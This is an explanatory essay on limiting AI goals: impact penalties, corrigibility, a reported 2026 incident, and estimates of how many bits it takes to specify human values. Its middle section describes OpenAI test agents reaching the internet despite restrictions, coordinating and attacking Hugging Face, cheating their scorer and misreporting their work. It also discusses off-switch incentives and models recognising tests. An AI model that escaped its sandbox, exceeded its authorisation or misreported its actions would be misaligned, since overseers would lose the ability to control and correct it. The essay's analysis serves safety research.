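$$R=\max_{w}\big|P(V_w\mid X,O)-P(V_w\mid\neg X,O)\big|$$

A random generator sends a message whenever the agent is off, so $O$ might have appeared anyway. The agent is now not penalized for the message's effects, but it is still penalized for any other influence, such as copying itself onto other computers. This version of the penalty therefore offers no protection against a disastrous message.

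It is safer to exempt a result from the penalty. Suppose the agent recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if it is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, its owners announce it. Without the agent, the chance of that announcement is one in a thousand. The penalty compares the world where the agent is on and the owners make the announcement with the world where the agent is off and they make it after a lucky random choice. Armstrong and Levinstein call the agent a "probability pump" because it makes the lucky outcome more likely but has to leave everything else as it would have been after real luck.

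Some jobs need a large impact, such as deflecting an asteroid with a laser. One proposal for these jobs uses two agents, Alice and Bob, who each work out one of the two coordinates for aiming the laser. Alice cares only about what happens if Bob is off. In that case the laser will miss, so she can give the correct coordinate and still have a low impact. Bob does the same, assuming Alice is off. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

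This is ingenious, but it works only while neither agent can see the other. A robot that assumed its partner was off and then met it would have to invent a complicated explanation, and nobody could predict how it would behave. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an agent might learn a general concept of low impact from such cases and apply it elsewhere, but they found no way to rule out perverse concepts, such as "nothing happens if the other agent is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on".

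### Preserving what the agent could do

A different approach is to penalise the agent for changing its own abilities. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers made a mistake in its goal. The designers can correct the goal immediately, but the equipment stays broken. Turner and colleagues want the robot to remain able to pursue the correct goal before it is told what that goal is. Damage such as spilt paint or broken machines gets in the way of many goals, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably protect its ability to pursue the right one.

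The designers supply a main reward $R$ and some auxiliary goals $R_1,\dots,R_n$. For each auxiliary goal, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did nothing but pursue that goal. Doing nothing is written $\varnothing$. The penalty is the total change in these figures, compared with doing nothing:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

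The agent then maximises the main reward minus the penalty, which it divides by the sum of its prospects if it did nothing:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

**A worked example.** A robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a box. It can walk round a vase or straight through it, and it has three auxiliary goals with these invented values:

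| | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Walk round the vase | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 5 | 7 | 14 |

The prospects from doing nothing add up to 20. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default value Turner and colleagues used, walking round scores 1 − 0.67 × 1/20 ≈ 0.97. Walking through scores 1 − 0.67 × 14/20 ≈ 0.53, so the robot walks round. If there were no way round, it would break the vase, because doing nothing scores 0.

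The penalty counts the three points the robot gains on goal C as well as what it loses. This matters most when somebody is about to switch the robot off. Hiding from its operators would improve its prospects for almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty.

The formula doesn't need to mention humans because the auxiliary goals can be random. In the experiments, each auxiliary goal assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state of a small grid world. The default was thirty such goals, but five were enough to prevent side effects. The complete goal therefore consists of the task, a few lines of algebra and a random number generator, making it by far the shortest of the limited goals that have a working demonstration.

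The agent faced five tests. In three of them it had to reach a square without causing a particular harm, which was wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, or disabling its off-switch. In the other two it had to leave a moving pallet alone, and to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. An ordinary learning agent passed only the pallet and vase tests. The full version of the method passed all five.

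It passed partly because Turner and colleagues had learned how easily small choices in the penalty go wrong. An agent that compared the world with its starting state interfered with the pallet, because the pallet's normal movement counted as a change. Another agent, which compared the world with what would have happened if it had never acted, rescued the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed.

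The off-switch needed special care. Suppose the agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay on, at one point per step, with each later point worth 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The simple formula compares these two values, so it penalizes the agent only one point for escaping human control. The full version projects nine steps ahead, predicts that an agent that keeps doing nothing will be switched off, and penalizes the agent for the difference between that outcome and staying on.

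The most basic objection is that the method protects the agent's abilities rather than people's. It treats injuring a worker and damaging a crate as equally bad if they change the robot's prospects equally, and one death among billions of people might barely change those prospects. Heitzig and Potham's formula protects people's abilities directly, but this requires a list of the people.

The right value of $\lambda$ is also hard to know beforehand. When Turner and colleagues set it above 1, the agent never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent operates and gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and a low long-run rate helps little if the first such outcome is irreversible.

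### Making correction the whole goal

Turner and colleagues limit the agent so that its designers can correct it later. A designer could instead build an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible, meaning that it lets its overseers correct, retrain or stop it.

Adding an off-switch clause to an ordinary goal doesn't limit the goal's reach. An agent might earn points for building cars until somebody presses a button, and then for shutting down safely. If it expects 10 points from cars and 1 from shutting down, it gains 9 by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by frightening people into pressing the button. Armstrong's "indifferent" agent, which gets the same expected score either way, would have no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to keep it working.

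In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that corrigibility should be the agent's only terminal goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. An agent that also wanted people to be happy, for example, would have a reason to resist any correction it thought would make them less happy.

Harms also thinks that corrigibility is much simpler than human values. Yudkowsky's designer had to explain worthwhile happiness one fact at a time, but corrigible behaviour seems to follow from the single idea that the agent regards itself as a possibly faulty tool and tries to keep its overseer able to find and repair the faults. This implies that it should stop when she tells it to, report its own mistakes, avoid irreversible steps, and not collect power that nobody asked it to have. The overseer might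 even be able to correct a small error in the goal, since a nearly corrigible agent would want her to find it.

This argument is attractive, but it rests on how simple the idea sounds. "Fault", "repair" and "able to" all need definitions. The hardest distinction is between informing the overseer and manipulating her. An agent can change her mind just by choosing which true statements to make, and saying when this is improper may require a good deal of knowledge about human values. Harms has tried to write down a formula, but he calls the result "faux" corrigibility. For now, the claim that corrigibility has a short definition is in much the same position as Hollerith's claim about goal system zero.

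An agent that simply follows instructions is similar to Harms's agent, but it would presumably obey an instruction to make itself impossible to stop. Harms's agent would at least warn the overseer that she was about to lose her power to correct it. An agent that follows instructions also has to interpret them, and the wish to get one's mother out of a burning building shows how much it would have to know to do that.

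Both goals refer to a human, the overseer. They require the agent to know less about her than a goal of carrying out her extrapolated volition would. The agent needs to know who she is and what she is telling it, but it doesn't have to work out what she would want after a thousand years of thought. Her values aren't built into the agent, and she supplies them a little at a time. The drawback is that everything depends on her, since a perfectly corrigible agent would be just as corrigible if its overseer were a tyrant.

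### Who the overseer is, and whether the disposition lasts

The agent also has to recognise its overseer. If the goal refers to one particular woman, it has to cover what happens when she dies, when she is drunk and when someone convincingly imitates her voice. If it refers to whoever knows a password, a thief can become the overseer. If it refers to a committee, the members may disagree. Each rule added to handle such cases makes the goal longer, and the agent can't ask the overseer to settle the doubtful ones, because it first has to know whom to ask. Harms's argument about small errors is weakest here, because an agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's identity would invite corrections from the wrong person.

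Even a well-defined limit may not survive as the agent becomes more capable and rewrites itself. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that their agent calculates its impact with its own machinery for estimating probabilities. If it altered that machinery, the calculated impact might shrink while the real impact grew. One can answer that an agent committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this fully reassuring.

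*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) is more encouraging. It proves that a certain agent remains corrigible in a broad range of model universes. The agent has an incentive to preserve its reward function, though it may swap the function for an equivalent one. To keep the proof manageable, the paper assumes that the agent leaves the function untouched whenever this leaves it no worse off, and that the universe meets a condition about preserving the function. So stability is possible in principle for an agent with an explicit reward function when these assumptions hold. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a neural network that learned its dispositions in training.

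### How trained systems keep to their limits

Developers do train such networks to follow instructions and stay within the scope of a task, but in July 2026 a large number of the networks failed to do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It gave the agents no internet access and intended them to work separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

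METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The figures are uncertain because METR, which evaluates AI systems, had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records.

The attack is a clear case of a small goal with a large reach. The agents' task was as modest as making a hundred paperclips. Most of them had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so they gained nothing.

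The agents often knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One paused after reasoning that the user had asked it to attack the practice target, not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. It partly understood that it needed permission but had little idea who could give it. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

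OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating and partly to the agents' persistence. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of agent runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. A limit that depends this heavily on the agent's surroundings isn't yet a terminal value of the sort Harms has in mind.

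OpenAI's account of the incident mentions no penalty on impact or on changes in attainable utility, so the incident did not test the formal proposals. In principle, Turner and colleagues' penalty is meant to discourage this kind of behavior, since controlling another company's servers makes an agent better able to pursue almost any goal. But they demonstrated it on grids with a few objects, and calculating it for the internet would be much harder. The number of agents would also have been a problem. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many agents can have a large impact together even if each has a small one, and they propose making every agent indifferent to what the others do or whether they exist.

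In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. In some tests it described its actions inaccurately. This would be among the worst possible faults in a corrigible agent, because an overseer can't correct what she doesn't know about. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (NDTV Profit) reports that Jain also said the model had become less inclined to give up on hard tasks. That kind of persistence had helped drive the July attack, and it is also much of what customers pay for.

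More capable models have not always been worse at keeping to their authorised scope. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, did this better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It made a similar claim for a cheaper model in October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

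The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The newsletter Transformer had already raised the concern that GPT-6 Astra might be behaving well to pass the tests. If so, good test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, and weaker still as models get better at recognising tests.

OpenAI has also limited its models from the outside. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. Such a restriction doesn't depend on the models' goals, but it fails if they find a way around it, as the agents in July did.

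## How many bits it takes to specify a human being

People who argue about whether a short goal can specify humans are often counting different things. "Specifying a human" can mean fully describing a body and brain, describing what humans value, or giving a reference that distinguishes humans from everything else. By one estimate, describing a brain takes 8,000 trillion bytes, while coordinates that locate a single person take about 41 bytes. Hollerith infers the length of a reference from the length of an exact specification, which fails if a short reference can pick out something that takes a long specification to describe.

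### A whole human being

A fertilised egg grows into a person largely by following its genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits:

$$3.1\times10^{9}\times2=6.2\times10^{9}\text{ bits}\approx775\text{ megabytes}$$

Compression would shorten the genome's description, and much of it may do nothing. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) reports a common belief that at most 10 to 15 per cent of the genome encodes relevant information. That would leave at most 75 to 115 megabytes, some of which describes parts of the body other than the brain.

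Once one genome is on file, a second person's genome takes much less information to specify. According to *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, one person's genome differs from a standard reference genome by about 5 million small mutations and 2,500 larger variants. Picking 5 million places out of 3.1 billion takes about 54 million bits, and giving the new letter at each takes about 8 million more. A list of the small mutations therefore needs less than 8 megabytes. This is a conditional description length, since it counts only the information that the reference genome doesn't supply.

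The genome contains nothing that a person has learned. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated the size of that learned information from how fast people store information in long-term memory and lose it. His subjects read three words a second and retained about 0.4 bits per word, or 1.2 bits a second. At that rate, the roughly 1.5 billion waking seconds in seventy years give 1.8 billion bits. Tests with pictures gave 3.4 billion, and an estimate based on people's knowledge of words gave half a billion. All of these are around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

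Language accounts for little of the information needed to specify a human being. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an average English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language, nearly all of them about word meanings and very few about grammar. To learn that much by age 18, a child has to take in an average of almost 2,000 bits a day.

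Counting the brain's hardware gives far larger numbers. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* cites estimates of between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, and supposes that each might hold a few bits. With $10^{14}$ synapses at 4.7 bits each, a brain would hold 59 terabytes. A working copy of a brain might need much more, depending on how much detail it has to include. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces these estimates from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom:

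| What the copy records | Items × bytes per item | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between brain regions | $10^{7}\times3$ | 30 megabytes |
| Connections between groups of neurons | $10^{13}\times5$ | 50 terabytes |
| Connections between single neurons | $10^{15}\times8$ | 8,000 terabytes |
| Chemical concentrations throughout each neuron | $10^{18}\times1$ | 1 million terabytes |
| The type, position and velocity of every molecule | $10^{25}\times31$ | 310 trillion terabytes |

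The 59-terabyte figure for synapses is about 470,000 times Landauer's estimate of what people remember. This is partly because brains are highly redundant. Patients who have half the brain removed to treat epilepsy typically recover well, and engineers can often shrink an artificial neural network considerably without hurting its performance. Landauer speculated that this spare capacity lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. His method could also miss a good deal, because it counts only what shows up in a memory test.

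All the hardware figures are upper bounds, since a shorter program might produce the same brain. The relevant figure depends on what the description is for. A machine might need terabytes of data about a particular woman to rebuild her after her death, but it doesn't need a description of her synapses in its goal just to care what happens to her.

### How far the genome limits the length of human values

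Dearnaley uses the genome to set an upper limit on the information needed to specify human values. He imagines a computer of unlimited power that has the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, some basic biochemistry and data about the Earth's climate. It could simulate humans atom by atom, then whole societies, and derive human values from the simulations. He therefore thinks the limit is about the size of the human genome, and perhaps ten or a hundred times lower because so much DNA has little effect.

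One objection is that a genome means nothing without a cell to read it. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* points out that aliens who received human DNA without instructions could not build a human. Software has the same problem. Tetris fits into 6.5 kilobytes, but another commenter guesses that an engineer who had never seen the console it runs on would need tens of megabytes of documentation.

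A third commenter replies that the design cannot come from the cell. In the video game Minecraft, a short number called a seed generates an entire landscape. The program is complicated, but it contains no information about what any player wants. If a player wants an arrangement of blocks that takes 100 bits to describe at a particular spot, she would have to try about $2^{100}$ seeds to find it. Random DNA similarly makes useless proteins, so the information that makes an organism work has to be in its DNA. This reply seems right about the inborn design. The cell's machinery still adds to the total, but by roughly the same amount however complex the organism is.

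Learning is a bigger problem for the ceiling. The commenter who used the Minecraft example also accepts that DNA can build a brain that learns and may end up containing far more useful information than the DNA. The extra information comes from the person's surroundings, and some differences between people come from chance events as the brain grows. A simulation could provide surroundings, because simulated parents would raise simulated children, but the simulated societies would have their own languages, religions and laws. Dearnaley allows for this by excluding whatever depends on history and social context. His ceiling therefore covers what humans would value in some typical human society. A designer who wants the values of the people now alive also needs data about actual history or a reference to it.

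The ceiling also depends on description length ignoring running time. No designer can simulate a society atom by atom, so the genome doesn't give her a usable statement of human values. Dearnaley thinks the more relevant question is how long the description would have to be for a machine only slightly cleverer than people to use it.

### Dearnaley's estimate

He answers by asking how much an AI would have to read before people could trust it with a task such as curing cancer. He bases his lower figure on parents and zookeepers. A few good parenting books contain about 10 megabytes and can noticeably improve how people raise their children, so he guesses 100 megabytes for everything parents learn about parenting. A zookeeper might need ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, which also come to about 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with illustrations.

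For the upper figure he imagines a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, sociology and ecology:

$$100\times100\times1{,}000=10\text{ million pages}$$

He estimates this at 100 gigabytes, or perhaps a terabyte if the books are well illustrated. His range for the description length of human values is therefore $10^8$ to $10^{12}$ bytes.

Much of this library isn't about values. Veterinary books mostly explain what causes what, and those facts belong in an agent's beliefs, so an AI that wanted people to be healthy could learn medicine itself. Other parts of the library concern values, such as how far parents should restrict a child's freedom to keep her safe. Nobody has separated the two, so a specification of the terminal values might be much shorter than Dearnaley's lower figure.

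The 100-megabyte figure also excludes the size of the language model that Dearnaley gives his AI to predict how people would react to a situation. The AI needs this model because it lacks parents' inborn ability to imagine how other people feel. Dearnaley considers the exclusion fair because developers will build such models anyway. But it makes the 100 megabytes a conditional description length, which a designer couldn't use for a machine that started from nothing.

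### The brain's innate steering system

The brain may offer a way to separate values from knowledge. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, divides the brain into two systems in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain. Its outputs start out useless and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and runs on rules that the genome sets in advance. Some of these rules trigger responses directly, such as goosebumps in the cold. Others send rewards to the Learning Subsystem. To simplify, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so two broadly similar learning systems pursue different things.

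In his *Book review* of Gareth Leng's book about the hypothalamus, which is part of this system, Byrnes guesses that fairly complete pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the human hypothalamus would be a few thousand lines long and certainly not millions, partly because only about 25,000 genes have to build the entire brain and body. One of its rules might be that a starving animal should feel hungry, tolerate more pain, get more reward from eating and have a lower sex drive.

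Three thousand lines of 40 characters would take 120 kilobytes, roughly a thousandth of Dearnaley's lower figure. This estimate is weak because Byrnes has low confidence in it and applies it only to the hypothalamus, and the brainstem has many rules of its own. Pseudocode also leaves terms undefined. A line such as "increase pain tolerance" is short because it relies on a body and nervous system that already give it a meaning.

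Byrnes thinks the Steering Subsystem cannot directly use the concepts a person learns. It contains no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce, and the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a friend. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) examines how innate rules could nevertheless lead to compassion, friendship and a sense of justice. This question is close to Sutskever's puzzle about how evolution made people care about their social standing.

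The mechanism that leads most people to care about others, whatever it is, fits into the genome, so a mind can acquire this concern without starting out with a definition of "person". That is good evidence against the idea that a reference to humans must be as long as a description of a human. But the mechanism works only in brains that grow up among people, and not in all of those. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about ethics correctly but have little motivation to act on the answers. He adds that nobody knows how to program a drive to do what a human supervisor wants.

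### Why a short reward function can produce long values

If 120 kilobytes of rules reward everything a child learns to want, it is tempting to conclude that her adult values are no longer than that. This is a mistake, because the rewards are only one of the things that shape what she learns:

$$K(\text{learned values})\le K(\text{rewards})+K(\text{learning method})+K(\text{experience})+c$$

Suppose twins with the same innate rules grow up in different adoptive families, one in Kyoto and one in Lagos. They may end up with different religions, manners and ideas about what children owe their parents. The information that distinguishes their values came from their surroundings, so no description of the innate rules contains it. Experience can also supply a lot of information. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* puts 150 megabytes of text at the high end of what an American child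 overhears before the age of ten, and that leaves out everything she sees and does.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, has a reward that depends only on who wins, but *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* estimates that its trained network takes up about 300 megabytes. The network encodes elaborate judgements about which positions are good. In the strict sense, though, its description is short. The program learned by playing against itself, so anyone with the training code, the rules of Go and the random numbers from the original run could reproduce the network exactly, given enough computing power. If a short program generated the random numbers, the whole description would be short. This doesn't work for the twins, because the designer has no copy of the world their experience came from.

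A designer who copied the brain's innate rules into a machine would therefore still have to choose the machine's upbringing. She would also have to copy the rules accurately. Byrnes points out that the same learning method can become very good at chess or Go, depending on its reward and training data.

### Starting from the values of mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest giving a machine a roughly correct version of human values and letting it learn the rest by observing people. They informally break human values down into the values of mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven list as common to all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

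Sarma and Hay hope that many human disagreements are about means. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may like spices and the second noodles, in which case a Thai restaurant would suit both. An AI that started from the values behind such preferences might find that people have more in common than they think. Sarma and Hay imagine it analysing the world's literature and films and gradually adding the finer points of human society to its mammalian starting point.

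They don't say how many bits this would save. By information theory, a starting assumption that makes the correct values $n$ times more probable saves $\log_2 n$ bits, so making them a million times more probable saves only about 20 bits. To save a megabyte, the assumption has to make them $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ times more probable, which it can do if it applies to every part of a long description. For example, a random letter of the alphabet takes 4.7 bits, while a letter of ordinary English takes about one bit, so knowing that a text of three million letters is in English saves more than a megabyte.

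It is unclear whether the seven systems would help so much. They explain why people become angry or fall in love, but not when anger is justified or whom one may marry. Rage and lust are as mammalian as care, and male lions kill the cubs of their rivals. Sarma and Hay expect the machine to learn much of what is specifically human from records of human culture. Their starting point may well be short, but it would be enough only for a machine with those records.

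### The length of a pointer

A pointer picks something out without describing it, like the number of a file on a disk. To choose one item from $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits:

| What the pointer picks out | Number of possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One cubic metre in the observable universe | $4\times10^{80}$ | 268 |
| One second since the Big Bang | $4.4\times10^{17}$ | 59 |
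| One living person, from a numbered list | $8\times10^{9}$ | 33 |

Specifying a person by place and time takes 327 bits, or about 41 bytes. With a numbered list of living people, 33 bits are enough. Larger targets in space and time need fewer bits than a single person does. A region the size of the Earth takes 198 bits and a particular century takes 27, so 225 bits locate everyone who will live on the planet this century.

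Even these figures are higher than necessary. The observable universe is the region whose light has had time to reach the Earth, so it is already centred on humanity. A machine could similarly measure distances from itself. Since its makers live on the same planet, it would need only about 70 bits to pick out a cubic metre from a volume the size of the Earth.

The human being in that cubic metre may need terabytes to describe, but the pointer is no longer for that. Hollerith's inference from "an exact specification is very long" to "an exact reference may not fit" is therefore invalid as it stands. A defender can repair it by arguing that coordinates are not yet a reference to humans in the sense that a goal requires. They leave a lot open:

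1. **How to read the coordinates.** The machine needs a world model that contains places and times, and a way to connect them with what its sensors detect. For a pointer this short, the constant that depends on the programming language could be far larger than the pointer itself.
2. **Which thing is meant.** The cubic metre also contains air, clothes and a great many bacteria.
3. **How to follow the person through time.** A second later she may be somewhere else. The goal has to keep track of her through sleep, illness and old age, and perhaps decide whether an exact copy of her mind is still her.
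4. **Who else counts.** A pointer to one woman doesn't determine whether the goal covers newborn babies, people born in a thousand years or people with heavily altered bodies.
5. **What to do for them.** The machine still has to find out what people want and what they would want on reflection.

A few extra bits seem enough to fill some of these gaps. A designer could point to a stored sample of human DNA and count as human any body whose genome differs from it at fewer than 0.5 per cent of places. Small mutations make one person differ from a reference genome at about 0.16 per cent of places, and chimpanzees differ from humans at more than 1 per cent, so the rule separates the two species. The rule doesn't have to contain the genome, and the threshold adds only a few bits.

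The rule would still count corpses, and it would exclude a human mind that ran on a computer. If "body" was badly defined, the rule would also count skin cells growing in a dish. A machine that maximised the number of "humans" might then fill the world with dishes, the kind of result that led Hollerith to think an inexact reference worse than none. Each exception needs a further rule. If 300 rules of 100 bytes were enough, they would take 30 kilobytes. But if every answer raised another question, as in Yudkowsky's dialogue about worthwhile happiness, the reference might be nearly as long as a description of human values. Nobody has written out the rules, so there is no reliable figure for the length of a complete reference to humans. The size of the genome and the number of synapses measure something else.

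### Whether there is a bit limit

A long reference to humans would be a problem only if it exceeded some limit on the size of a goal, and that limit would also have to leave room for the proposed replacement. If a goal could contain only 300 bits, a full definition of "intelligence" or "accurate model" might not fit either, and goal system zero would have the same problem as a goal about humans.

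Storage limits how large terminal values can be, but the limit is very high. A terabyte, Dearnaley's upper figure, fits on an ordinary hard drive, and the weights of trained AI models can already fill terabytes. Even the 8,000 terabytes needed to describe a brain's connections would fit in a data centre.

Checking is harder. People read 200 to 300 words a minute. At 250 words a minute and six bytes a word, one person would need about 1,100 hours, roughly half a working year, to read 100 megabytes. A terabyte would take more than 5,000 working years. A large organisation could divide the work, but clauses that different people had approved might still conflict. Reading a goal is also not enough to know what a powerful agent will do with it, as the one-sentence wish about the burning building shows. Checking takes more work as a goal gets longer, but it doesn't become impossible at any particular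 length.

The clearest limit in bits comes from training. Developers of current systems mostly train a network on examples, judgements and rewards instead of writing its goal as a formula. When a person says which of two answers is better, her choice conveys at most one bit. A million choices convey at most 125 kilobytes, about the length of Byrnes's pseudocode, and Dearnaley's lower figure of 100 megabytes would take at least 800 million. Rewards can convey even less, because a single success or failure may be the only feedback on thousands of actions. This limit applies only to information that has to come from the judgements, so if a system has already learned about human values from other data, the judgements only have to select those values.

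A goal's length hardly affects whether it stays stable under self-modification, since a machine can copy a long goal exactly. The risk of mistranslating the goal into a new world model depends on which terms it contains. A trained network usually has no separate goal file to protect, and further training can alter a simple goal as well as a complicated one.

Checking is the most serious of these constraints for the systems of 2026, almost regardless of how long their goals are. Whatever goals a network has are spread over its weights, where nobody can read them as a list of clauses. Developers have to judge them mainly from the system's behaviour, so they could miss a one-sentence goal as easily as a thousand-page one. An instruction to stay within the authorised task is very short, yet hundreds of OpenAI's agents still attacked Hugging Face in July. Compactness would help a designer who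 could write the goal directly into the machine, as Hollerith's argument assumes, much more than it helps a developer who has to produce the goal by training.

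## Whether language models make human values cheap to refer to

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict an enormous amount of text, mostly by and about people. To predict it well, the model has to learn what people are like, what they want and what they call good. A designer who builds an agent on such a model may be able to write the word "good" and rely on what the model has learned about its meaning, instead of defining it herself. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are already available to the agent, so they don't add to the goal's conditional description length.

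A model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A machine that already has those weights needs only 27 more bytes for the instruction "do what's best for humanity".

Goals that leave people out also become easier to specify, because a language model has concepts of intelligence, control and accurate belief too. But if the shortcut works, Hollerith can no longer argue that a reference to humans might not fit into the goal.

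### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released that March, should make people more optimistic. It usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected this part of the problem to be harder.

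Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to giving designers a function that takes an outcome and returns its value, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether it is good. Designers need such a function because a machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so they couldn't use what it knows. Barnett grants that MIRI never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people. He put GPT-4's accuracy near that of an average human, which he thought was the right standard because Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building was about capturing the judgements an ordinary wisher would make.

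A commenter summarized the dispute in terms of bits. In this summary, MIRI's view is that human values are complex, so a machine is very unlikely to end up caring about them by chance. Barnett's is that a designer can now refer to them in very few bits, by writing a line of code that queries GPT about what is good. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

Another commenter replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Others thought the comparison was unfair, because a stranger lacks the context and thinks far more slowly than the machine, while a language model could be part of the machine and share its world model.

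That answers the complaint about speed, but the telephone example still shows that a reference can be short and bad. The quality of the judge matters more as the agent gets more powerful. Suppose a model scores plans correctly, except that one plan in a million is disastrous and gets the highest possible score. A person who compares ten plans will almost certainly not meet one, but an agent that searches a billion will find about a thousand. An average human's judgement may therefore be good enough for advice about a flat tyre but far from good enough to guide such a search.

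According to an Arbital entry that Barnett also quotes, a rule for working out human values from evidence is plausibly much shorter than the values themselves, but as of 2017 every formal proposal for such a rule had failed almost immediately. Asking a language model is a new proposal of this kind. People can run it, but nobody can write down what it computes except by copying out the weights.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

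In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky said that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what humans approve of. He thinks it is straightforward in theory to make a machine's beliefs accurate but hard to shape its preferences. In his view, the complexity of value matters because getting something so complicated into a machine's preferences is harder and more dangerous than getting a single bit in.

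MIRI's slogan for this was "the genie knows but doesn't care". Rob Bensinger, who worked there, explained that the designers write the first version's goal while the machine is still too simple to understand them. They can't just tell it to adopt human values once it works out what those are, because that instruction also has to be in code, and the machine doesn't yet understand what "human values" means. By the time it does, it has a different goal and no reason to give it up.

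Language models reverse this order. The model learns what people mean by "good" before anyone trains it to pursue anything, so the designers can refer to a concept that already exists. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, granted that one possible argument for pessimism doesn't apply to language models, namely that humanity would be completely foreign to a machine developed with little exposure to people. He didn't recall anyone relying on that argument, and said the hard part had always been making the machine care.

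Whether training will select the right concept depends on which other concepts the model has. Another commenter on Barnett's post suggested looking at a goal's complexity given the world model, and asking which goal is the simplest that also does well in training. Suppose developers reward answers that people rate highly. "Do what is good for the user" would do well, but so would "do whatever the user will rate highly", and a model trained on text about flattery and salesmanship has that concept too. If the learning process halves a goal's chances for every extra bit of length, and the second goal is ten bits shorter, then it starts out about a thousand times as likely as the first.

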